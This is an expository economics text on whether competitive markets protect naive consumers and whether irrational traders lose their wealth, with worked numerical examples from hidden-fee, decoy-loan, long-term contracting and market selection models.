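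They first reply that firms that must compete on price and quality will probably compete on terms too. They admit that this is not fully satisfactory, because terms take more effort to evaluate and some people dislike reading contracts. They therefore suggest that, in markets like the one for dryers, a regulator should presume that firms have imposed a clause as a monopolist would if the clause is obscure and more than a third of comparison shoppers ignore terms.

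The dryer figures show roughly how much protection this rule would leave. If 35 per cent of buyers compare and two-thirds of those also compare terms, about 23 per cent of all buyers would leave over a bad clause. A clause that saved the shop $50 per dryer would raise its margin from $200 to $250, but the shop would still lose money on the change if more than 20 per cent of its customers left. With 23 per cent leaving, the clause would have to save about $60 per dryer to be profitable. Fewer readers are enough to deter a clause that saves the shop less, and 5 per cent would be enough for one that saved $10. But people also have less reason to read a clause that costs them little, and a contract may contain many such clauses.

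Schwartz and Wilde also reply that firms may start to compete on terms they once concealed. In the late 1950s the standard car warranty appeared in fine print and obscure language, and apparently nobody explained the risks to buyers. In the 1960s manufacturers began to compete extensively on warranty coverage. This shows that obscure terms need not last, but manufacturers can advertise a better warranty. A firm that dropped an unpleasant clause its customers had never heard of would have to teach them about the clause before dropping it could win any business.

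The informed-minority argument also fails if firms can tell the two groups apart, since a firm could then give comparers a good deal and exploit everybody else. Schwartz and Wilde answer that telling them apart is too expensive in what they call mass transactions, where a shop serves many people quickly. A shop might try to get customers to sort themselves by selling good and bad widgets side by side at the same price, but this works poorly. Suppose half of its 100 customers can recognise a good widget and the rest choose at random. If the shop stocks 50 of each, all 50 experts want good widgets and so do 25 of the others, which makes 75 people for 50 good widgets. If it stocks 75 good widgets and 25 bad ones, demand for the good ones rises to about 87. Disappointed experts will go elsewhere, so Schwartz and Wilde expect shops to specialise, with some selling good widgets and others selling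 bad ones at a different price.

Schwartz and Wilde's answer is weaker for sales in which the buyer and the salesperson talk at length, such as new car sales. They suggest that these markets may have enough knowledgeable buyers to discourage dealers from studying each customer, partly because magazines rate the products. They also cite a study in which researchers posed as car buyers. Dealers quoted a poorly dressed black man an average of $3,836 and a well-dressed black man an average of $3,754. Schwartz and Wilde thought the difference seemed small, but they called discrimination a potentially serious concern and cautioned against applying their analysis to individual sales of this kind. The same limit would apply to any firm that can easily learn about its customers before making them an offer.

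### Contracts that suit some buyers and harm others

In the model with two contracts, one could measure the damage by counting the exploitative ones. Schwartz argues in a later article, *Regulating for Rationality*, that often no contract can be counted as exploitative, because the same terms are good for some people and bad for others. A borrower in a steady job with good prospects may sensibly take a variable-rate mortgage, since he can expect to afford higher payments later. Another borrower may take the same mortgage because he is too optimistic about house prices and plans to refinance, and he may lose his home if prices fall. Schwartz calls the two borrowers observationally equivalent, since a regulator who sees only the contract cannot tell them apart.

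Schwartz uses "mismatch cost" for what a consumer loses by making a contract that her rational self would have rejected. Suppose the terms of a mortgage are worth $1,000 to each of two borrowers, one of them an optimist, and the price is $800, so both appear to gain $200. If the optimist also has a one-in-ten chance of a $20,000 loss that he would have avoided by borrowing less, his expected mismatch cost is $2,000 and his expected overall loss is $1,800. The mortgage still benefits the other borrower, so banning it would harm him.

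This argument makes it harder to estimate how many naive consumers a market harms, and it weakens the case that careful shoppers protect them. Schwartz's other example is a credit card with a low introductory rate and high late fees. A consumer with good self-control may prefer this card because she will pay on time, or because she would rather pay an occasional fee than borrow from a payday lender. She has no reason to switch cards because more impulsive customers pay high late fees. The 1979 argument requires shoppers to want much the same terms as other consumers, and Schwartz and Wilde saw no reason at the time to think that the two groups differed widely. But if people who can avoid late fees are also more likely to compare cards, that is a reason to think they do.

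Schwartz is nevertheless cautious about regulation. In the abstract of *Regulating for Rationality*, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Alan Schwartz Article Argues for Assuming Rational Consumers*, he accepts that people make many reasoning errors in laboratory experiments but denies that regulators can simply assume the same errors in markets. He says psychologists have no theory that predicts when actual consumers will make these errors. People also have different biases, and nobody can say how several biases interact in one person or what happens when consumers with different biases trade in the same market.

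He therefore wants regulators to study how consumers actually behave before they intervene. When the facts are unavailable or ambiguous, he thinks they should assume that bias did not affect the consumer's choice, because this assumption respects autonomy, is coherent and is easy to administer. He also thinks disclosure can correct some reasoning errors, so regulators should not be too quick to replace it with rules about what contracts may contain.

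Public Citizen's title overstates the scope of Schwartz's proposal, since he explicitly rejects the idea that regulators should assume everyone is rational. His default determines who must produce evidence when a regulator wants to change a contract. It would apply equally to a market of sensible borrowers and to a market of optimists whose mistakes nobody has documented, so it is no evidence that the consumers in either market are coherent.

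## Models in which competition leaves exploitation in place

A bank that expects to collect $60 in unforeseen fees from a new customer should be willing to spend up to $60 to recruit her. If several banks want her business, they should keep improving their offers until they have given back the whole $60. According to this safety-in-markets argument, competition for naive consumers returns to them what firms gain from their errors. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, report that officials often use similar reasoning to argue that competition policy is the best form of consumer protection. The argument works if all customers are naive and equally keen on the product. Economists have since shown how it can fail when customers differ, when firms sell contracts with options, or when prices cannot fall far enough.

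### Hidden fees and the curse of education

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson published the standard model of hidden fees in 2006, and Laibson's notes illustrate it with banks that have no market power. An account costs a bank $100 a year to provide. Add-on services cost the bank nothing but bring in $60 from each naive customer. Half of customers are naive and underestimate what the account will cost because they don't think about the fees when they open it. The other half are sophisticated and avoid the fees, which takes effort equivalent to a $10 cost.

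The bank collects an average of $30 per customer in fees, so competition pushes the price of an account down to $70. Naive customers pay $130 in total. Sophisticated customers pay $70, or $80 counting the effort of avoiding the fees. The bank breaks even because the lower price returns all the fees to customers, but half of that money goes to sophisticated customers, who paid no fees. If everyone were naive, the price would fall to $40 and each customer would pay $100 in total, which is what her account costs the bank.

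A rival, which Laibson calls Transparency Bank, offers an account for $100 with no extra fees and explains to naive customers what they have been paying. Once they understand the fees, they don't switch, because they can stay where they are, avoid the fees and bear $80 instead of $100. The rival therefore gains no customers from the money it spent on educating them. In general, if a share α of customers is naive and pays fees of F, the discount is αF, and an educated customer stays as long as the discount exceeds the effort of avoiding the fees. With these numbers, the rival would attract educated customers only if fewer than one in six customers were naive.

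Laibson calls this the "curse of education", because educating a consumer makes her unprofitable. Sophisticated customers have no reason to educate naive ones either, since the price would rise from $70 to $76 if the naive share fell from 50 to 40 per cent. In Schwartz's account, sophisticated shoppers protect naive ones by leaving firms that offer bad contracts, but in this model they prefer to stay because other people's mistakes subsidise them.

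A low advertised price also attracts people who would be better off without the account. A naive customer who values the account at $90 opens one because it seems to cost $70, and then pays $130. Even if everyone were naive and got her own fees back through a lower advertised price, somebody who valued the account at $60 would open one because it seemed to cost $40, and end up paying $100. *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market* calculates that, if demand is linear, the resulting waste equals half the discount multiplied by the number of extra customers. Doubling the discount also doubles the number of extra customers, so it quadruples the waste. In an extreme case, an industry might exist only because its customers underestimate what they will pay.

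Education can also be unprofitable when customers misjudge quality rather than price. A seller of bottled water gains nothing by explaining that American tap water is just as good. Laibson's notes include a model in which firms sell identical goods, and each customer misjudges the value of every good by a random amount and buys the one that looks best. Customers tend to choose the good they overrate most, and the firm that sells it can charge extra because the next best looks worse to them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the markup with a thousand firms is still 48 per cent of the markup with ten, and with a million firms it is still 32 per cent. Markups are proportional to the size of customers' errors, so firms have no incentive to make their products easier to compare.

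### A loan with a decoy

In the bank example, naive customers lose because other people share their discount. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) shows that borrowers can suffer large losses even if all of them are naive, they understand every term of the contract and lenders make no profit. The borrowers are mistaken about how they will behave later.

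A borrower receives an amount c at date 0, then repays q at date 1 and r at date 2. The interest rate is zero, and repaying an amount x costs her k(x), which rises faster as x grows. When she signs, she wants to maximise c − k(q) − k(r). At date 1, she will instead minimise k(q) + βk(r), where β is below 1 because she then puts less weight on later costs. She believes when she signs that she will use a weight β̂, which is higher than β. (Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that she doesn't favour the present when she signs, because signing takes effort and the loan pays for later consumption.)

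Suppose k(x) = x²/2, with amounts in thousands of dollars, and β = ½. A sophisticated borrower knows her own weakness and asks for a contract that fixes her repayments. She borrows $2,000 and repays $1,000 on each date. By her preferences at signing, the loan is worth $1,000 to her after subtracting the cost of repayment.

A lender offers the naive borrower $3,000 and lets her choose at date 1 between two ways of repaying:

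- She can pay $1,732 at once and owe nothing more.
- She can pay $1,000 at once and $2,000 at date 2.

At date 1, the single payment costs her 1.732²/2 = 1.5. The two payments cost 0.5 + ½ × 2, which is also 1.5, so a tiny concession persuades her to choose them instead. When she signs, she expects to make the single payment and thinks the loan is worth $1,500 to her, but it turns out to be worth $500. The lender would lose $1,268 if she made the single payment, and offers it only to get her to sign.

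The size of her mistake doesn't matter. Suppose she thinks her weight on later costs will be 0.51 when it will really be 0.50. With a weight of 0.51, the two payments would cost 1.52 and the single payment 1.50, so she is certain that she will repay early. The lender also has no reason to adjust the contract to her beliefs. He wants to maximise c − k(q̂), where q̂ is the decoy payment, while breaking even and leaving her just willing to delay. Breaking even means c = q + r, and just willing to delay means k(q̂) = k(q) + βk(r). Substituting both gives

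q + r − k(q) − βk(r).

This is largest when k′(q) = 1 and βk′(r) = 1, which gives q = 1 and r = 2. Neither condition includes her belief β̂, so a borrower who is almost right about herself gets the same contract as one who is completely wrong.

Competition does not help the naive borrower, because lenders compete by making the decoy more attractive and the loan larger. If a lender offered her the sophisticated borrower's contract, which she values at $1,000, she would turn it down for one she values at $1,500. The lender who wins her business collects exactly the $3,000 he lent.

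With a simpler contract, a small mistake would have small consequences. Suppose a lender advances $2,000, asks for $1,500 at date 1 and charges two dollars at date 2 for every dollar the borrower postpones. She repays $1,000 on each date. If she believes her weight on future costs will be 0.51 instead of 0.5, she expects to repay about $1,007 and $987, so she misjudges the loan only slightly. Heidhues and colleagues therefore favour rules against large penalties for postponing small amounts.

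They also warn that a reform that benefits sophisticated borrowers may harm nearly sophisticated ones. If lenders could offer only one-period loans, both the sophisticated borrower and the nearly sophisticated one, who believes in 0.51, would borrow about $1,800 and refinance at date 1, and each would gain about $900. Allowing long-term contracts raises the sophisticated borrower's gain to $1,000 but cuts the other's to $500.

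### When prices cannot fall far enough

In the models so far, competition eliminates firms' profits. When hidden fees are very large, this may require firms to pay customers to sign up. Suppose the bank's fees are $160 rather than $60. If everybody were naive and wanted an account, competition would push the price to −$60, and the bank would pay each new customer $60. But people with no use for an account would then open one, take the money and avoid the fees.

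Heidhues and colleagues use the term "arbitrageurs" for people who would open an account for the gift and avoid the fees. Suppose arbitrageurs find this worth the effort only if the gift exceeds $10, and every bank gives each new customer $10. The banks then attract only naive customers and make $50 on each, which is $160 in revenue minus the $10 gift and $100 in costs. A bank that offered $11 would win all the naive customers and make $49 on each, but it would also attract every arbitrageur and lose $111 on each. If there are as many arbitrageurs as naive customers, that bank would lose money overall. No bank therefore offers more than $10, and all of them go on making $50 per customer, however many banks there are.

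Here the threat of arbitrage preserves excess profits, although in finance arbitrage is supposed to eliminate them. The outcome depends on how many people are after free money. With these numbers, the banks certainly keep their profit if naive customers make up less than about 69 per cent of everyone who might open an account. With two banks, if the naive share is above about 81 per cent, fees cover the cost of the arbitrageurs as well, and profits return to zero. Between these shares, either outcome is possible.

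Heidhues and colleagues suggest that retail banking often resembles the profitable case. German banks earned an average of €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions. Even if a bank's costs were €1,500 and each customer stayed only a year, it would have to give new customers more than €1,000 each to return its profits, and many people would open an account just to collect the money. Las Vegas casinos make so much from gamblers that they can afford to offer cheap rooms and flights, even though some visitors take these offers without gambling. Hotels elsewhere earn so little from minibars and telephone calls that competition can return these earnings through lower room rates, without hotels having to pay guests to stay.

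The price floor also changes the effect of regulation. When banks cannot lower the up-front price any further, a cap on one charge does not lead them to raise another. Critics of consumer protection often argue that firms will respond this way, and banks would do so in the example with $60 fees. But if a regulator cuts the $160 fees to $140, the banks still give new customers $10, because competition keeps the gift at that level. Naive customers then pay $130 instead of $150, and the bank's profit falls from $50 to $30.

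### Long contracts with naive consumers

Heidhues and Kőszegi's loan lasts for three dates. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) extend a similar model over many periods and reach a much more favourable result. They find that the welfare loss from naivety about present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight, disappears as the contract gets longer.

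The paper begins with a three-period example, which is easier to follow if total income is 81 units of food. The consumer is naive, and on day 1 she maximises √c₁ + ½(√c₂ + √c₃). A contract without options would give her 54 units on day 1 and 13.5 on each of the next two days. A firm instead offers her 24 units on day 1 and a choice on day 2. She can then take either nothing that day and 150 units on day 3, or 24 units that day and 7 on day 3. On day 1 she expects to wait for the 150 units, which makes the offer as good to her as the contract without options. On day 2 she prefers the 24 units, so she ends up with 55 units in total and the firm keeps 26.

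Competition forces firms to give the 26 units back. In equilibrium, she eats 36 units on each of the first two days and 9 on the last, having expected to eat nothing on day 2 and 225 units on day 3. Gottlieb and Zhang measure her welfare by her long-run preferences, which weight all three days equally here:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan by long-run preferences | 27 | 27 | 27 | 15.59 |
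| Naive consumer, exclusive contract | 36 | 36 | 9 | 15.00 |
| Sophisticated consumer, exclusive contract | 54 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.70 |
| Naive consumer, borrowing and saving freely | 54 | 21.6 | 5.4 | 14.32 |

With more periods, the firm uses the same trick repeatedly. Each day the consumer expects to give up food tomorrow in return for a feast at the end, and when tomorrow comes she postpones the sacrifice by another day. She can't postpone it beyond the last day, so she eats the same amount every day until then. If her income is 27 units a day, her long-run utility falls short of the maximum by 3.8 per cent over three days, 1.2 per cent over ten and 0.4 per cent over thirty. By the theorem, if consumers also discount the future at a steady rate, the loss itself approaches zero as the number of periods grows.

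Sophisticated consumers do not benefit in this way. On day 1 they want too much food for that day and get a contract that provides it, and the first day still matters however long the contract is. A naive consumer would therefore be worse off if she learned the truth about herself, even though nobody subsidises her. Heidhues and Kőszegi's sophisticated borrower does better than the naive one only because she signs her contract before she is tempted.

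The consumer in the example believes a promise of 225 units from a firm that will receive only 81 from her. Over longer periods, the firm may have to promise even more. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in their *Corrigendum* that the model may have no equilibrium if there is a limit to how much utility food can provide. In that case, there may be no promise large enough, and a firm can always profit by moving more of the promised food into the future. Their theorem still holds in any equilibrium, and one always exists if utility has no upper limit, as in the square-root example.

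The result also fails in some common situations:

- **Firms do not know how present-biased each consumer is.** A patient customer who took the contract above would actually wait for the 225 units. Firms therefore distort the contracts for less patient consumers to keep patient ones away, and those consumers save too little however long the contracts last.
- **Consumers can deal with several firms at once,** as they can with credit cards. The consumer could borrow elsewhere to eat on day 2 and then collect the 225 units.
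- **The contract is about work instead of consumption.** Suppose a naive worker with the same bias has to do 31 hours of work in five days, and the cost of each day's work rises with the square of the hours. Each day she leaves twice as much for the next, so she works 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, although by her long-run preferences she should work 6.2 hours a day.

Gottlieb and Zhang's result also holds if consumers can leave a contract or if firms don't know how naive consumers are. If one firm has all the bargaining power, the outcome is still eventually efficient, in the sense that no change could make the consumer better off without hurting the firm. But she ends up worse off than if she had refused the contract.

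In *Naïve stochastic present bias and credit*, Citanna and Siconolfi (2022) relax another assumption by letting each person's present bias vary from day to day, for example because of stress. Firms know the probabilities, and consumers are too optimistic about them. The optimal contract then makes future consumption unpredictable, and the resulting loss need not disappear over a long horizon. Consumers with a strong enough motive to save as a precaution may borrow less than sophisticated ones. Citanna and Siconolfi argue that Heidhues and Kőszegi's consumers borrow too much because Heidhues and Kőszegi's model lets them borrow only once.

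### Penalties without time inconsistency

All these lenders penalise people for spending early. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) shows that similar contracts can arise when borrowers have time-consistent preferences and correct beliefs, so the penalties alone do not establish that borrowers are naive and time-inconsistent.

In their model, a borrower's patience varies at random. Suppose that each period she multiplies next period's utility by 0.9 with probability ¼ and by 0.4 with probability ¾. If she is impatient today, she prefers 50 units of utility now to 100 next period, which are worth only 40 to her. If the same choice lies some periods ahead, she prefers the 100 units, because her average factor is 0.525. Her choice can switch when the date arrives because she then learns how patient she is, though this may look like a change of mind. She could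 have written down in advance what she would do in each case and followed the plan.

Such a borrower would like a contract that gives her more in patient periods, when later consumption is worth more to her. The lender can't see how patient she is, so the contract must discourage her from claiming to be patient when she isn't. The patient option therefore provides most of its consumption late and offers earlier consumption on worse terms. If her beliefs are correct, a regulator who also can't see her patience cannot improve on this contract. The penalty for consuming earlier therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the contract exploits her.

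Chatterjee and Garrett also consider a borrower who thinks she may be patient in future but never is. If she is almost certain that she will be patient, she has nearly the same consumption as Gottlieb and Zhang's naive consumer. Gottlieb and Zhang would call a long contract with her nearly efficient because it suits her long-run preferences. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, she has no separate long-run self, so they judge the contract by the impatient preferences she turns out to have. By that standard, she consumes too late, and the inefficiency persists however long the contract lasts.

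### Why the no-Dutch-book theorem still holds

These models are consistent with the Laibson–Yariv theorem, which allows consumers to be wrong about themselves but not about prices. The bank's naive customer thinks an account costs her $70 when it costs her $130, so the argument that every trade preserves the value of what she owns does not apply to her.

Heidhues and Kőszegi's borrower makes the same kind of mistake as Laibson and Yariv's naive consumer, but she signs an exclusive contract whose options only her lender can change, so competition ends once she has signed. She still suffers no Dutch book, because the interest rate is zero and she repays the same $3,000 she borrows. But she loses the benefit of a smaller loan and more even repayments.

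If she could borrow from another lender at date 1, she would use that loan to make the single payment of $1,732, and the first lender would lose $1,268. Lenders would then stop offering decoys. Gottlieb and Zhang show that without exclusive contracts their consumer borrows and saves each day at the market interest rate, as she would in Laibson and Yariv's market. The last row of the table shows this case. She eats all 81 units but has the lowest long-run utility of the four cases, so by that measure a market that protects her from Dutch books leaves her worse off than a contract that a firm designed around her mistake.

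## Whether irrational traders lose their wealth over time

Version (a) of the market argument says that irrational agents go broke. This requires their losses to accumulate until they have too little wealth to matter, but a naive borrower may take out a bad loan every few years and still earn enough to repay it. Economists usually trace the idea to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953, who were writing about firms. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to calculate how to maximise profits. Friedman replied that businesses that happen to act like profit maximisers will prosper and expand while others lose resources, whatever their managers are thinking.

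Alchian made a weaker claim. He compared competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). If no firm maximises profits, the winner won't either. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the argument to share traders. He argued that those who forecast better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would count for more in the price and move it towards the true value. This is the market selection hypothesis, in which agents who err lose wealth to those who do not, until they no longer affect prices.

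Even for firms, the hypothesis can fail when profits are uncertain. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, so a run of losses eventually exhausts them. A firm that keeps larger reserves than its owners would like has some chance of surviving forever, so the old firms in an industry may be those that did not maximise profits.

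### Two traders and a coin

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) gives a simple model of selection among traders. A coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. An accurate trader believes this, while a mistaken trader believes the chance is 50 per cent. Both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each round they consume the same fraction of their wealth and bet the rest. Because of their logarithmic utility, they divide their bets between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. They then split the whole pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

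| | Accurate trader | Mistaken trader |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 30 | 25 |
| Bet on tails | 20 | 25 |
| Wealth after heads | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Wealth after tails | 44.4 | 55.6 |

Of the 100 units bet, 55 are on heads, so a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.55. This is the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Both traders pay the same price, so it cancels out when one compares them. Heads multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore changes on average by

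0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020

per toss. The mistaken trader starts with half the wealth, so the ratio is 1. By the time he has 1 per cent, it is 99. Since ln 99 is about 4.6, this takes about 228 tosses on average. Luck matters a good deal along the way, and after 228 tosses there is still a 6 per cent chance that he is the richer of the two.

His average loss per toss on this scale is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to his beliefs. If the true probabilities are ρₛ and his are qₛ, this is the sum of ρₛ ln(ρₛ/qₛ) over all outcomes, which is zero only if his beliefs are correct. For small errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. If he believed the probability was 0.55, he would fall to 1 per cent after about 900 tosses.

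Those numbers are large if each toss stands for a year. After a working life of forty annual bets, the mistaken trader would typically still have 31 per cent of the wealth. If each mistaken trader were then replaced by another who started with half, mistaken traders would never disappear. *In Praise of Investor Irrationality* (La Blanc and Rachlinski, 2005) makes a similar point about restaurants. Most new ones fail, but each owner may try only once, and other optimists keep opening new ones. The paper describes a conventional view that selection works much faster in financial markets, where irrational investors look like "sitting ducks". The coin example supports that view only if investors make many independent bets and their errors are large.

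As the mistaken trader loses wealth, the price of a heads ticket rises from 0.55 towards 0.60. Blume and Easley observe that the wealth shares change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would. If a Bayesian starts by giving the two traders' theories equal credence and one toss lands heads, her confidence in the accurate theory rises to 54.5 per cent. The accurate trader's share of the wealth rises to the same figure.

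Prices can only converge on a belief that some trader holds. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, and two traders with equal wealth believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. The first price is 0.6, which is exactly right. But the second trader's relative entropy is slightly larger (0.0226 against 0.0201), so after about 1,900 tosses he will have only 1 per cent of the wealth and the price will be close to 0.5. Selection has made the price less accurate by removing the worse forecaster. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticises the standard models for this reason, since they select a single most accurate agent and lose any accuracy that came from averaging opposite biases.

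### The survival theorems

Logarithmic utility makes the arithmetic easy, but the result holds more widely. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who choose both their savings and their investments. He found that if traders are equally patient and some of them have correct expectations, everyone who survives has correct expectations. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every efficient allocation, and so to every competitive equilibrium, in economies that meet these conditions:

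- Markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims to goods in every possible event at every future date.
- Traders discount the future at the same rate.
- The total supply of goods neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards zero.

Traders also maximise expected utility and have time-separable preferences. Their attitudes to risk make no difference.

The proof compares what two traders will pay for the same claim. Each buys claims to food after a given history of events until its marginal utility, multiplied by the probability he or she gives that history and by a discount factor, is proportional to its price. Call the accurate trader A and the mistaken one M. For any history h that lasts t periods,

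u′(M's consumption) / u′(A's consumption) = k × (β_A/β_M)ᵗ × P_A(h)/P_M(h),

where the βs are the traders' discount factors, P_A(h) and P_M(h) are the probabilities they gave h in advance, and k is a constant. (The two utility functions can differ.) With equal discount factors, only the last term changes over time. In the coin example its logarithm rises by 0.020 a toss on average, so the whole ratio grows without limit. A cannot consume more than the economy contains, so her marginal utility cannot fall to zero. M's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which means that his consumption shrinks to nothing. He has willingly sold his food in the futures he thought unlikely, and one of those futures has arrived.

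When discount factors differ, the trader with the highest value of ln β minus relative entropy eventually holds nearly all the wealth. For example, if the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.98, their values are −0.051 and −0.040. The accurate trader's share of the wealth then falls from half to 1 per cent in about 420 rounds, and the price settles at 0.5.

Even traders who learn the truth can lose their wealth in this kind of competition. Blume and Easley consider Bayesians who all learn it eventually but have different numbers of parameters to estimate. Those with more parameters learn more slowly, and their share of wealth tends to zero. This takes a very long time. When two traders differ by one parameter, the ratio of the faster learner's wealth to the slower learner's grows only with the square root of time. Ignoring constants, the ratio would take almost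 10,000 observations to reach 99.

The theorems depend on traders choosing how much to save. Sandroni cites an earlier result by Blume and Easley for traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth. In that case, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth win, but if nobody does so, the best forecasters need not prosper. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and bets are at even odds. A trader who knows the true probability but is twice as risk-averse as a logarithmic trader puts only 55 per cent of her bets on heads. She loses ground to a logarithmic trader who wrongly believes the probability is 63 per cent, because he puts 63 per cent of his bets on heads, which is closer to 60.

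### When some bets are unavailable

In complete markets, an accurate trader can bet against every mistake other traders make. Blume and Easley construct an example in which she can't, because the only investment is a single asset that doubles the money put into it each period. She knows the return, but a rival always expects the asset to triple his money. People in the example save more when they expect a higher return, so she saves a quarter of her wealth each period and he saves three-eighths.

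Both earn the same return, but he saves more, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by 50 per cent each period. If they start with equal wealth, she has less than 1 per cent of their combined wealth after twelve periods. If they could also bet on whether the asset would double or triple, she could take his money. The example is contrived, since he is wrong every period and never learns, but the argument requires only a missing market and an optimist who saves more because of his optimism.

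The accurate trader is not obviously worse off when her share of wealth shrinks toward zero. She could have saved as much as her rival but chose to consume sooner. Survival measures influence over future prices, and a trader who spends her money on things she likes may reasonably not want that influence.

With incomplete markets, even correct beliefs and greater patience don't guarantee survival. *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) describes two people who have correct beliefs and can trade only one short-lived asset. One has logarithmic utility and owns goods only at the start. The other has a different utility function and receives an uncertain income for ever. Even if the first is slightly more patient, her consumption is certain to fall towards zero.

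They also prove that if markets are incomplete and incomes move among a fixed set of levels with stable probabilities, then in most such economies someone whose income is always above some positive minimum cannot vanish, even if she is impatient or has false beliefs. With complete markets, the same person could sell claims to all her future income and lose everything. Most workers cannot sell their wages thirty years in advance, so their regular income keeps their losses from becoming total.

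*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) goes further, arguing that restricting trade can improve welfare when people's beliefs differ.

### Noise traders and the limits of arbitrage

Noise traders are people who trade on signals that contain no information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, argue that noise traders can make it dangerous to bet against them. Suppose a share pays 5 a year for ever and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so the share is worth 100, but noise traders are pessimistic and it sells for 90. It is a bargain for an investor who can hold it indefinitely. But an investor who has to sell next year will get whatever noise traders are willing to pay then. If that is 80, he loses 5 even after collecting the dividend.

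In their model, each generation of investors has to sell to the next, so rational investors buy cautiously and the price can stay wrong even though the dividends carry no risk. Noise traders may also earn higher average returns than rational investors because they take on more of the risk that their own moods create.

However, high average returns do not ensure survival. A gamble that multiplies wealth by 1.6 or by 0.5 with equal probability raises average wealth by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 0.8, so a person who keeps staking everything will almost certainly end up poor. The 1989 model also fixes the number of noise traders in each generation, so it can't show whether they would die out.

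In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues model noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are and take excessive risks. These traders can still come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one. Blume and Easley object that the traders in this model do not affect prices. If they owned most of the market, prices would reflect their errors, and rational traders could profit from those errors.

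Blume and Easley also object to the claim that a lucky few can keep noise traders rich as a group. If infinitely many independent gamblers took the gamble above, the group's wealth would grow by 5 per cent a round for ever. With a thousand gamblers, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that even one of them has as much as he started with after 500 rounds. The objection is right about the very long run, but over a few dozen rounds a large group would have enough lucky members to behave much like an infinite one.

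"The Limits of Arbitrage" (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives another reason why errors may persist. Specialists usually carry out arbitrage with other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results, whereas textbook arbitrage is riskless and needs no capital. A fund might spend $100 million on an asset that sells for $80 and will certainly pay $100 in two years. If the price falls to $60 in the meantime, the fund's holding is worth $75 million. The opportunity is now better, but the clients see a 25% loss and withdraw $25 million. The manager has to sell a third of the holding at $60, which may push the price down further.

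A manager who foresees this will keep some cash in reserve, so the original error will also last longer. She can know exactly what the asset is worth and still be unable to correct its price. The noise trader on the other side doesn't necessarily lose money, since he may have sold to her at $80 and bought back at $60. Economists use this theory to explain the arbitrage gaps they have observed in real markets.

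### Influence without wealth

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their wealth has become negligible. This contradicts Cootner's assumption that traders who lose their wealth also lose their influence.

The pricing rule from the coin example helps to explain how. Suppose the true chance of a crash is 0.1 per cent, and everyone believes this except a trader with 1 per cent of the wealth, who thinks it is 20 per cent. A ticket that pays 1 in a crash then costs 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.003, which is three times what it would cost if she also had the right odds. If the crash comes, she will own two-thirds of all wealth. Each round without a crash reduces her share by about a fifth. She affects the ticket's price because she would be rich in a crash, which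 is the only time it pays.

Kogan and colleagues report that the reverse can also happen, with irrational traders surviving but not affecting prices. In a more general paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that the effect on prices depends on how volatile traders' shares of consumption are, not how large. Version (a) holds only if irrational agents lose both wealth and influence, so evidence that they are poor is not enough to establish it.

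### Separate attitudes to risk and time

In standard utility functions, one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to let consumption vary over time. Many financial economists now use recursive preferences, which separate the two. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) shows that with such preferences, an agent with false beliefs can survive alongside one with accurate beliefs, or even drive the accurate agent out of the market.

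We can work through a case using the formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the published version of his paper. Suppose the economy's output has a volatility of 20 per cent a year, and an optimist overestimates its growth by 8 percentage points. Both agents have a risk aversion of 2. We first assume that each spends the same fraction of wealth whatever return they expect.

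The optimist and the accurate agent both survive, because whoever has less wealth grows it faster. When the optimist has almost no wealth, the accurate agent's demand sets prices, and risky assets return 8 percentage points more than safe ones. The optimist borrows to hold twice his wealth in risky assets. This raises his average return by 8 points, but the added volatility lowers his growth by 6, so his wealth grows 2 points a year faster than hers. When the accurate agent has almost no wealth, the optimist has bid up risky assets until they return no more than safe ones. She holds only safe assets and avoids the volatility that lowers his growth by 2 points a year, so her wealth grows faster than his.

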